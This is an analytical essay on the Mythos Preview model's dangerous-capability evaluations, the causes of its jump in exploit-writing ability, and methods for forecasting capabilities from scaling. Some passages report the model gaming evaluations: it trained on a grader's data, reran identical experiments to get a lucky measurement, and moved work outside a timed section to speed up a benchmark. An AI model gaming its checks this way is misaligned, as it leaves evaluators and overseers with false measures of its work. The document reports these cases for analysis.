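In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work, and that the results were similar to those of earlier models. Over a dozen specialists also examined the model. Their median rating was 2 out of 4, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. They found that it was very good at pulling together published research but tended to overcomplicate plans and often failed to challenge users' bad ideas.

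### AI research

Anthropic tested whether the models could do pieces of AI research, mostly by asking them to make something faster or more accurate. Its results for the last three models are:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
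| Speeding up language-model training | 16.5× | 34× | 52× | 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |
| A second set of internal tasks | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | none given |

Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on all six tasks, but the gains are hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on three of the tasks, so scores can vary considerably between models for no obvious reason. Opus 4.6 also achieved a 427-fold speed-up on the first task when it used experimental software, which was more than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard software. Mythos Preview also cheated in two new ways, one of which was training on the data that the grader used, and Anthropic excluded those runs.

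An outside group gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. The model found four of them, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the same four. However, the problem was clearly defined and gave fast feedback, which makes it easier for an AI than most research.

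Anthropic's staff were less impressed with the model as a colleague. Only one of the 18 surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. In one optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished, many on identical code, to try to get a better measurement by chance.

### How much of the unevenness comes from the tests

Scores near the top of a scale can't rise much, so a test that Opus 4.6 nearly passed will hide improvement. To allow for this, one can compare odds, the number of successes for each failure. A rise from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 90% to about 95%. For tests with a maximum score, the odds changed as follows:

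| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, defences off | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12 |
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws | 67% | 83% | 2.4 |
| "The Last Ones", average share of steps | 50% | 69% | 2.2 |
| Writing a compiler | 66% | 77% | 1.8 |
| Second long virology task | 91% | 94% | 1.5 |
| Virology questions with images | 48% | 57% | 1.4 |
| First long virology task | 79% | 81% | 1.1 |

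The calculation is rough, because several of these tests give partial credit and some have a true maximum below 100%. Epoch AI thinks about 5% of CyberGym's tasks are too vague to complete reliably. It also uses an updated score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would cut the 2.4 to 1.7. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch privately that only 60% to 70% of the flaws may be exploitable, even with defences off.

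Even so, the cyber gains are still larger than the biology gains, and most of the difference looks real. A ceiling could explain the small change on the second virology task, but not on the image questions, where Mythos Preview still fell well short of a full score. The trial of laboratory plans also left plenty of room for improvement.

The table also shows a large jump in writing complete exploits but much smaller gains in triggering known flaws and working through a network, which suggests that cyber ability as a whole did not grow twelvefold. ExploitGym requires a model to produce a finished result that either works or doesn't, and nobody ran a comparable test in biology. A smaller jump of that kind in biology could therefore have gone unnoticed, though the human trials make a large one unlikely.

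Most of the AI research tasks have no maximum score, so scores can keep rising as models improve. But recent models have all passed nearly every threshold that Anthropic had set for ruling out dangerous ability. The remaining question is whether a model can replace researchers on long, vague projects. The tests don't measure that, so a sudden gain in this ability could go unrecorded.

I suggested earlier that hacking may be prone to jumps because it gives clear feedback.

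These results only partly support that idea, because the research tasks also had automatic scores, but the largest improvement on them was about twofold.

### The dispute over the size of the jump

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, noting that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June and concluded that whether the accusation is fair depends on whether it refers to exploiting flaws or finding them.

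For exploits, Epoch combined about 15 security tests into one index. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch, the two models had looked equal partly because some testers used the early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

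The comparison with Opus 4.6 makes the jump look bigger than it was for the industry as a whole. Mythos Preview had about ten times as many successes on ExploitGym as Opus 4.6, but only about three times as many as GPT-5.4, the best older model in the table, which had 54. GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos Preview's total and exploited more flaws in the Linux kernel. But with standard defences on, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was about two to one on ExploitGym and much larger on ExploitBench. "Step change" seems a fair description of its ability to write exploits.

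The evidence about finding flaws is weaker, because spending rose at the same time. Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded publicly. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

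Spending can have a large effect on results, and someone who saw only the results could easily mistake a bigger budget for a better model. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for a total of under $20,000, and found a serious flaw that had been there for 27 years. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, a thousand runs would find it 63% of the time, but a hundred runs would find it only 10% of the time.

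Mozilla's figures have the same problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that a scan with Opus 4.6 led Mozilla to fix 22 security-sensitive bugs in one version of Firefox, and that Mythos Preview then identified 271 flaws in a later version. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and identifying a flaw isn't the same as fixing a security-sensitive bug.

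Epoch also cites evidence that older models were already good at this. The security company AISLE says that small, openly available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, but those tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find.

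Comparisons that hold the effort roughly fixed show a moderate gain. Carlini's team ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of the program, the most severe outcome, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did. The experiment therefore shows a moderate improvement in finding flaws but an abrupt one in making serious use of them.

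In independent tests by the security company XBOW, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. However, Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

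Epoch's conclusion seems right to me on this evidence.

Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessor at writing exploits. Its improvement at finding flaws on a fixed budget was smaller and less certain. The model also raised fewer false alarms and judged the severity of flaws better, which saves human reviewers a lot of work.

### Which thresholds Anthropic judged crossed

Anthropic assesses its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the system card, Anthropic considered four areas:

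| Area | What would count | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Hard to be confident; Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Significant help towards catastrophes far worse than COVID-19 | Not crossed |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Wide access and enough independence to raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Applies, as it did to some earlier models |
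| Automated research | Replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, or roughly doubling the pace of AI progress | Not crossed |

On new weapons, Anthropic relied heavily on the specialists, who found the model weak at original scientific work. Anthropic would have considered it a serious sign if at least a third of them had given the model the top rating, but none did.

Anthropic was less sure about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. Mythos Preview's general capabilities had risen faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers. It based its judgement mainly on the experience of its staff, who used the model extensively and didn't think it seemed close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. That is a reasonable basis for a decision, but outsiders can't check it.

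None of the four areas covers hacking, where the model had improved most. Anthropic says its policy did not require it to withhold the model from general release, so the restriction was a separate decision. OpenAI's framework does include cybersecurity thresholds, and it would have required a formal judgement on a model with the same abilities.

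## How far training compute explains the 2026 jumps

Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws on ExploitGym as Opus 4.6, and a larger training run is one obvious explanation. To show that scale alone caused the gain, Anthropic would have to train a version of Opus 4.6 with more parameters on more text, then give it the same tests. It would have to keep the data mixture, training methods, post-training tasks and test token budget the same. Anthropic has published no such comparison, and the two models that outsiders can compare probably differ in all of these respects.

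A complete experiment would also need a model with Mythos Preview's newer recipe but only Opus 4.6's compute. This table puts the two real ExploitGym totals beside invented ones for the missing models:

| | Opus 4.6's compute | Mythos Preview's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6's recipe | 15 | 30 (invented) |
| Mythos Preview's recipe | 40 (invented) | 157 |

Here the extra compute doubles the number of successes if it comes before the new recipe, but nearly quadruples it if it comes after. When causes amplify each other's effects like this, there is no single correct percentage of the jump to attribute to compute. We can still ask how much each cause could have contributed, and whether the jump could have happened without it.

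### A larger pretraining run

Anthropic has disclosed very little about how it made Mythos Preview. In the system card, Anthropic lists the kinds of training data (web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models) and mentions "substantial post-training". It doesn't give the number of parameters, training tokens or operations.

A figure of 10 trillion parameters has circulated, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, guessed in a blog post that the model has 10 to 20 trillion, because the newest chips had made it practical to train and run models of that size. He calls the post highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

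Even a confirmed parameter count wouldn't be enough to calculate the training compute. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with ten trillion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 24 times the largest known run. But many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and only that part counts towards the compute. If Mythos Preview has ten trillion parameters but uses a tenth of them for each token, and it trained on 30 trillion tokens, its run took 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about a third of the largest known run, and the first estimate is nearly 70 times as high.

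Price is another clue to a model's size. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much as its predecessor and suggests that it may be about five times as large. This is reasonable because a bigger model needs more computation for every token. But the price also includes a profit margin, and a company short of chips can charge more for its most sought-after model.

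Price is also no guide to how much text the model was trained on. If Mythos Preview has five times the parameters, training compute rose fivefold if Anthropic used the same amount of text, and 25-fold if it used five times as much. If most of the higher price is profit margin, compute may have risen very little.

With those two figures, one can make a rough estimate of what scale could do without any other change. On the corrected Chinchilla constants, five times the compute removes about a quarter of the reducible loss, and 25 times removes about 44%. Suppose that an exploit takes 32 equal steps and that the error on each step falls in proportion to the reducible loss:

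| | Error per step | Flaws exploited, out of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 12% | 15 |
| With 5 times the compute | 9% | about 44 |
| With 25 times the compute | 6.7% | about 97 |
| Mythos Preview | 5.3% | 157 |

The result hardly depends on the number of steps, but it depends heavily on the assumption about errors, which nobody has tested in hacking. It also relies on the assumption that all flaws are equally hard. Under these assumptions, a fivefold increase in pretraining scale would produce much less than the real gain, while a 25-fold increase would produce more than half of it. Pretraining scale could therefore be an important cause, but only if the increase was very large.

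Todd thinks such an increase is one of the two likeliest explanations for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend. The other is chance, including the possibility that Anthropic had fallen behind and was catching up. He points out that a company can't keep making unusually large increases, so this one would have brought forward gains that would otherwise have come with later models. If the increase explains the lead, progress should have slowed again after Mythos Preview.

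Millidge also expects that the model is bigger, but he doesn't think size explains its hacking ability. He thinks more pretraining brings broad, modest gains, so a spike in one area points to another cause. The results partly support him, since the biology scores rose much less than the exploit scores. However, a broad, modest gain can still cause a spike on a long all-or-nothing task, such as writing a complete exploit.

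### Practice on tasks that software can check

Anthropic says Mythos Preview's ability to hack came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy (working for a long time without human help). The company says it did not explicitly train the model to hack.

Millidge suspects that Anthropic did train the model on cyberattacks, and that this was the main cause of the jump. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and there is plenty of freely available software to attack. Anthropic had already built the tools to let coding agents practise safely. It had also been testing its models' hacking ability for safety reasons, and could easily have turned those tests into training tasks.

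He also argues from precedent. In 2025, models improved dramatically at mathematics and programming contests and at long coding tasks after developers trained them on such problems. He says that once his own team set up suitable practice tasks, small models reached levels that had recently required models with a trillion parameters. These are good reasons to think that such training would work, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic did it, and he offers no direct evidence.

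The scores also fit both accounts. Mythos Preview improved most at hacking, substantially at software engineering, and less in most other areas. One would expect this pattern if Anthropic had added hacking exercises, but also if better coding had carried over into hacking.

Coding practice can train security skills even if nobody labels it as security. Suppose a training task gives the model a program that crashes when it opens a certain file, and rewards a repair that passes a set of tests. To find the fault, the model has to:

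- read unfamiliar code and work out which value goes out of range;
- build a small file that triggers the same crash;
- run the program in a debugger and see which part of memory the bad value overwrites.

An attacker does all of this too, but must also choose overwriting values that make the program run the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. That step is hard, but a model that has practised thousands of repairs has much less left to learn than one that has only read about them. Long coding tasks also reward a model for persisting after a failed attempt. This matters for exploits, which Opus 4.7 tended to give up on early.

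Practice with automatic checks may also teach a model to find gaps between what a system checks and what its designers intended, because the reward depends on what the checker measures. Finding such gaps is a large part of hacking. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to make a training program run faster. It noticed that one function ran outside the timed part and moved all the work there. Anthropic had not seen earlier models do this in the same tests, but one incident isn't enough to tell where the behavior came from.

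So the two accounts may be closer than they sound. A company could truthfully say it had not trained a model to hack even if thousands of its coding tasks involved repairing security flaws. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing the share of its reinforcement-learning tasks that involved finding or exploiting flaws. Better still, it could test a version of the model trained without those tasks.

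Post-training also depends on the quality of the base model, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. A modest gain from pretraining can therefore decide whether a new kind of practice works. If a model succeeds at an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a developer who lets it try 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, in which case the model learns almost nothing. If a better base model succeeds once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts yield about ten successes to learn from. Millidge similarly says that existing coding skills would have got the model past this barrier.

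OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses but very different abilities, which is the best evidence that post-training matters a great deal. It doesn't show that post-training has to include hacking.

### Longer runs on each task

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests of frontier models with many different token budgets. No model finished "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack, on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI had previously capped its shorter hacking exercises at 2.5 million tokens. With that cap on the simulation, it would have recorded no completed attacks before or after Mythos Preview, and therefore no jump in completions.

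A larger budget isn't enough, though. On ExploitGym, extra hours helped Mythos Preview but hardly helped Opus 4.6.

AISI found the same difference between older and newer models more generally. It estimated models' time horizons on hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, then raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million. The horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models.

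That sevenfold gain came without any change to the models. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the time horizon at the lower budget had been doubling every 67 to 91 days. At that pace, new models would take six to eight months to produce a sevenfold gain. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so the token cap affects how fast progress appears to be.

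In AISI's data, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, even in the successful agent run that used the fewest. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

More tokens stop helping at some point. On a medical test where agents had little chance to check their own work, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. In earlier work on difficult hacking tasks, AISI found that the cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose. Beyond that point, extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts in which the model had already made a mistake it couldn't recover from or met a problem it couldn't solve.

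Training compute and test-time compute can partly substitute for each other. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much test-time compute to make up the difference. At that rate, AISI's twentyfold increase in tokens had about the same effect as 8.5 times as much training compute. This is only an average over many tasks, and MIRI also found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every level of test-time compute.

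MIRI also found that larger models gain more from each additional token on long, hard tasks. If Mythos Preview is larger than Opus 4.6, some of its advantage in long runs may come from its training compute. AISI's comparison can't separate the effect of training compute from that of better post-training, because it groups models by release date, not size.

### AI-assisted research before Mythos Preview

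AI systems could also have caused the jump by helping to design the model. Anthropic considered this because its capabilities index, the AECI, had begun to rise faster. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its earlier leading models and another to the recent ones, trying three different models as the break point. The recent line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on the break point. These estimates are very uncertain, partly because few of Anthropic's tests are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well.

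Anthropic concluded that AI assistance was not the reason for the gains. The people responsible for the gains it could identify said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped much. In the first weeks of internal use, staff also claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed, or that the model had carried out a method a person had specified.

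The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says they are the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research. They also compare the contributions of humans and AI assistance, rather than those of better methods and more compute. Making a much larger training run succeed could count as human research, so the interviews don't show how much compute contributed.

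The timing supports Anthropic's conclusion more strongly. Anthropic was already using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, so any AI help with its development came mostly from older models. Todd reports that in February, researchers estimated they were about twice as productive with Opus 4.6 as they would have been without AI, and he thinks people overestimate such gains.

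For Mythos Preview itself, Anthropic's technical staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity. Progress speeds up by less than that because researchers still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require a roughly fortyfold gain in productivity. If the pace grows as a power of productivity, a fourfold gain would speed up progress by only about 30%. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that the productivity gain was about 1.6-fold, and he calculates that this would speed up progress by about 20%. A speed-up of 20% to 30% couldn't explain a trend that had become at least 1.86 times as steep.

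### METR's review of Anthropic

By the autumn, AI assistance seems to have become much more important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of the question. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw training and compute data, scores for unreleased models and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

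The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the AECI 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and tentatively estimates AI's share at about 80%.

This doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, because the 80% describes October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic must have done much of the work on Mythos Preview around then. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that they can't explain why it has lasted.

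METR's finding also doesn't mean that compute contributed nothing. Suppose that an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. Suppose also that growing compute provided 6 of the original 10 points and better methods provided the other 4:

| Source of progress | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 6 | 6 |
| Better methods | 4 | 13 |
| Total points a year | 10 | 19 |

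Compute grows as fast as before, so it still adds 6 points. All 9 extra points come from better methods, and if AI assistance accounts for 80% of those, it adds about 7. In this example, growth in compute causes none of the acceleration but still provides nearly a third of the progress, slightly less than AI assistance. The split between 6 and 4 is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any split. AI assistance also needs chips to run the assistants and to test the ideas they help produce.

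METR's estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Because METR measured general ability, its figures don't show what caused any particular gain in hacking.

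The review does bear on Todd's theory of a one-off increase in compute, which predicts that progress would take one step up and otherwise keep its old pace. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at the public models can argue that this happened, with the step at Mythos Preview. When the unreleased models are included, progress stays faster than its old pace after Mythos Preview. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. If their scores are right, a single large training run can't explain Anthropic's progress over the whole year, though it could still explain much of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

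Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and acknowledges that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but because the work is harder to check, the 80% estimate deserves much less weight than the finding that progress sped up.

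McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. Anthropic gave its conclusion on 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

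Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met only if the doubling plausibly comes from AI doing research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its review of Anthropic's risk report and did not see the unredacted version. Based on the public version, she thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed it too.

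### Whether later models needed the same compute

If a model trained with far less compute matches Mythos Preview at hacking, that level of ability doesn't require a training run as large as Mythos Preview's. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on both ExploitGym and "The Last Ones" within the same month, so the ability did not depend on a method that only Anthropic had.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5.5's training compute, so this isn't a direct test of whether less compute would have been enough. An indirect comparison is possible because GPT-5.5's loss was close to GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips and running time imply that GPT-4.5's training took at most about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If loss is a fair guide to a base model's quality, a run of that size can support hacking ability close to Mythos Preview's, and the 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP that a ten-trillion-parameter model might need would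 be far more than necessary.

The cheaper Claude models provide less support for the training compute explanation. Opus 4.7 did far worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits and never got past the V8 sandbox. A smaller size could explain that, but so could its lack of persistence. A better test would make Opus 4.7 work for as long as Mythos Preview did. If it still failed at the same stage, lack of persistence would not be the explanation.

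If GPT-5.6 Sol already belonged to OpenAI's efficient line, its high ExploitBench score suggests that strong exploit writing was soon no longer limited to the most expensive models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have expected competitors to catch up. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of "a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back.

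Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would provide the clearest test, because their developers often publish enough to calculate the training compute. The evidence so far is limited. AISLE showed that small open models could recognise flaws, but did not show that they could find and exploit them. Millidge predicts that existing open models could reach Mythos Preview's level within about a year, by roughly April 2027, if given the right practice.

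A later model that matches Mythos Preview with less compute doesn't necessarily show that the larger run was unnecessary. If training methods become four times as efficient each year, a model released six months later needs only half the compute for the same result. Matching Mythos Preview six months later with half its compute would therefore be ordinary progress, while matching it with a twentieth would be strong evidence that the larger run wasn't necessary. The later model might also have learned from text written by a larger one, and would then depend indirectly on the larger model's training run.

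### The four causes compared

The last column rates the evidence that each cause helped to produce the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

| Cause | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | A price about five times as high, according to Todd; no disclosed size or compute | Weak. A 25-fold increase could explain much of the gain, but a fivefold one probably couldn't. |
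| Post-training | Automatic checks suit reinforcement learning; GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses but different abilities | Moderate for post-training in general. Weak for deliberate training in hacking, which Millidge suspects and Anthropic denies. |
| Test-time compute | AISI saw no completed 32-step attack on fewer than 30 million tokens | Strong that long attacks need it. Weak as the reason for the lead over Opus 4.6, which gained little from extra time. |
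| AI-assisted research | Anthropic's interviews and the timing count against it; METR finds a large effect by October 2026 | Weak for Mythos Preview. Moderate for Anthropic's general progress later in the year. |

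## Predicting a larger model's abilities from smaller models

A developer usually has to plan safeguards for its next model before it knows what that model can do. Small models are cheap to train, so researchers have tried to forecast a large model's abilities from models trained with a tenth, a thousandth or even less of the compute. They can often forecast the large model's loss well, but its abilities are harder to forecast, especially on tasks the small models can't do at all.

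### The two-step method

Most of these forecasts take two steps. First, the developer trains several small models by the same recipe, measures their losses and extends the curve to the compute it plans to use for the large model. Then it estimates how often a model with that loss would succeed at a given task. A success rate has to stay between 0% and 100%, so forecasters usually assume an S-shaped curve:

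success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the model's loss, L₀ is the loss at which a model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steep the curve is.

The second step causes most of the trouble. Suppose three small models each attempt the same 100 hacking tasks, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss. This table compares their invented results with a gentle curve (k = 10) and a steep one (k = 35):

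| Compute | Loss | Tasks solved | Gentle curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 0 of 100 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 10× | 1.90 | 1 of 100 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 100× | 1.83 | 3 of 100 | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| 1,000× | 1.78 | not yet trained | 4% | 17% |
| 10,000× | 1.75 | not yet trained | 5% | 41% |

The two curves fit the small models equally well, because each gives about a 5% chance of exactly these results. But the steep curve's prediction for the next model is more than four times the gentle curve's. If a safety policy set its threshold at 10%, the next model would cross it on the steep curve, while on the gentle curve even the model after that would stay well below it.

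A bigger test would let the developer tell the two curves apart without training a larger model. On 10,000 tasks, the gentle curve predicts about 44 successes for the smallest model, and the steep one predicts about one. This only works if the true relationship is a single S-curve. If the tasks also require a skill that none of the small models has learned, both curves could be wrong.

### The forecasts of GPT-4 and Llama 3

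The best-known forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on code from the company's own codebase, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as a power of compute, the same kind of formula that fitted GPT-3's addition scores. If that average halved with each tenfold increase in compute, a typical pass rate of 1% would rise to 10%, then 32%, then 56%. A forecaster with the right formula can therefore predict a steep rise.

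The company excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training finished. It plotted only the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It says the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

This success is little evidence that the method can predict new abilities, because the method needs problems that even the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model it used had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast would leave out a dangerous ability that no small model has ever shown, as it left out the 15 hardest problems.

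OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that reversed. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did much better than the smaller models.

Meta made a similar forecast for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP and measured their loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. It used the trend in loss as compute increased to predict the large model's loss, then used an S-curve to convert that loss into a predicted score. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though the large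 model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones.

Meta also fitted the S-curve to its older Llama 2 models, which shortened the extrapolation. The largest of these took roughly 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about a forty-fifth of the new model's compute. GPT-3.5 had already scored 85% on the same test, so the ability wasn't new.

Both forecasts date from a time when post-training mattered less. On the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, GPT-4's base model did as well on average as the post-trained model. Reasoning models have changed this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which models with similar training compute differ widely because of post-training. A forecast based only on small base models would miss the gains from post-training.

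### Why many tasks are hard to predict

GPT-4 and Llama 3 may also have been favourable cases. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 language tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

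Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. On the CommonsenseQA test, the scores of one research group's models improved steadily, while those of another group's models rose and fell. The groups used different model designs and numbers of answer choices. Lourie and his co-authors acknowledge that their data come from only two projects and that better techniques may make forecasts more reliable. In one case, the trend seemed to be missing only because the models' losses were too close together.

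Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identified one reason that a larger model's test scores are hard to predict. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests and tracked how the model's raw probabilities on each question determined its final score. The probability of the right answer usually rises steadily with compute. But the model gets the question right only if it gives that answer a higher probability than every wrong option, and the probabilities of the wrong options also change with compute.

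For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 1% and the most probable wrong answer 0.5%, while a larger model gives them 3% and 4%. The right answer's probability has tripled, but the larger model gets the question wrong because it rates the wrong answer as more likely.

On ARC Challenge, the raw log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Comparing the right answer with the wrong options reduced that share to 40%, and then marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Using the Brier score didn't help, even though LaMDA's sudden gains had disappeared under that score in Schaeffer's 2023 paper. The 2024 paper suggests forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

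A model's average score over dozens of tests is easier to predict than its score on a single test, but a safety threshold usually concerns a particular ability. A forecast of general ability could be exactly right even if the model turned out far better than expected at writing exploits and slightly worse at everything else. That forecast would be useless for deciding on cyber safeguards.

Newer methods drop parts of the two-step approach. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts test scores directly from the training budget, using 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast scores from the records of existing open models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves.

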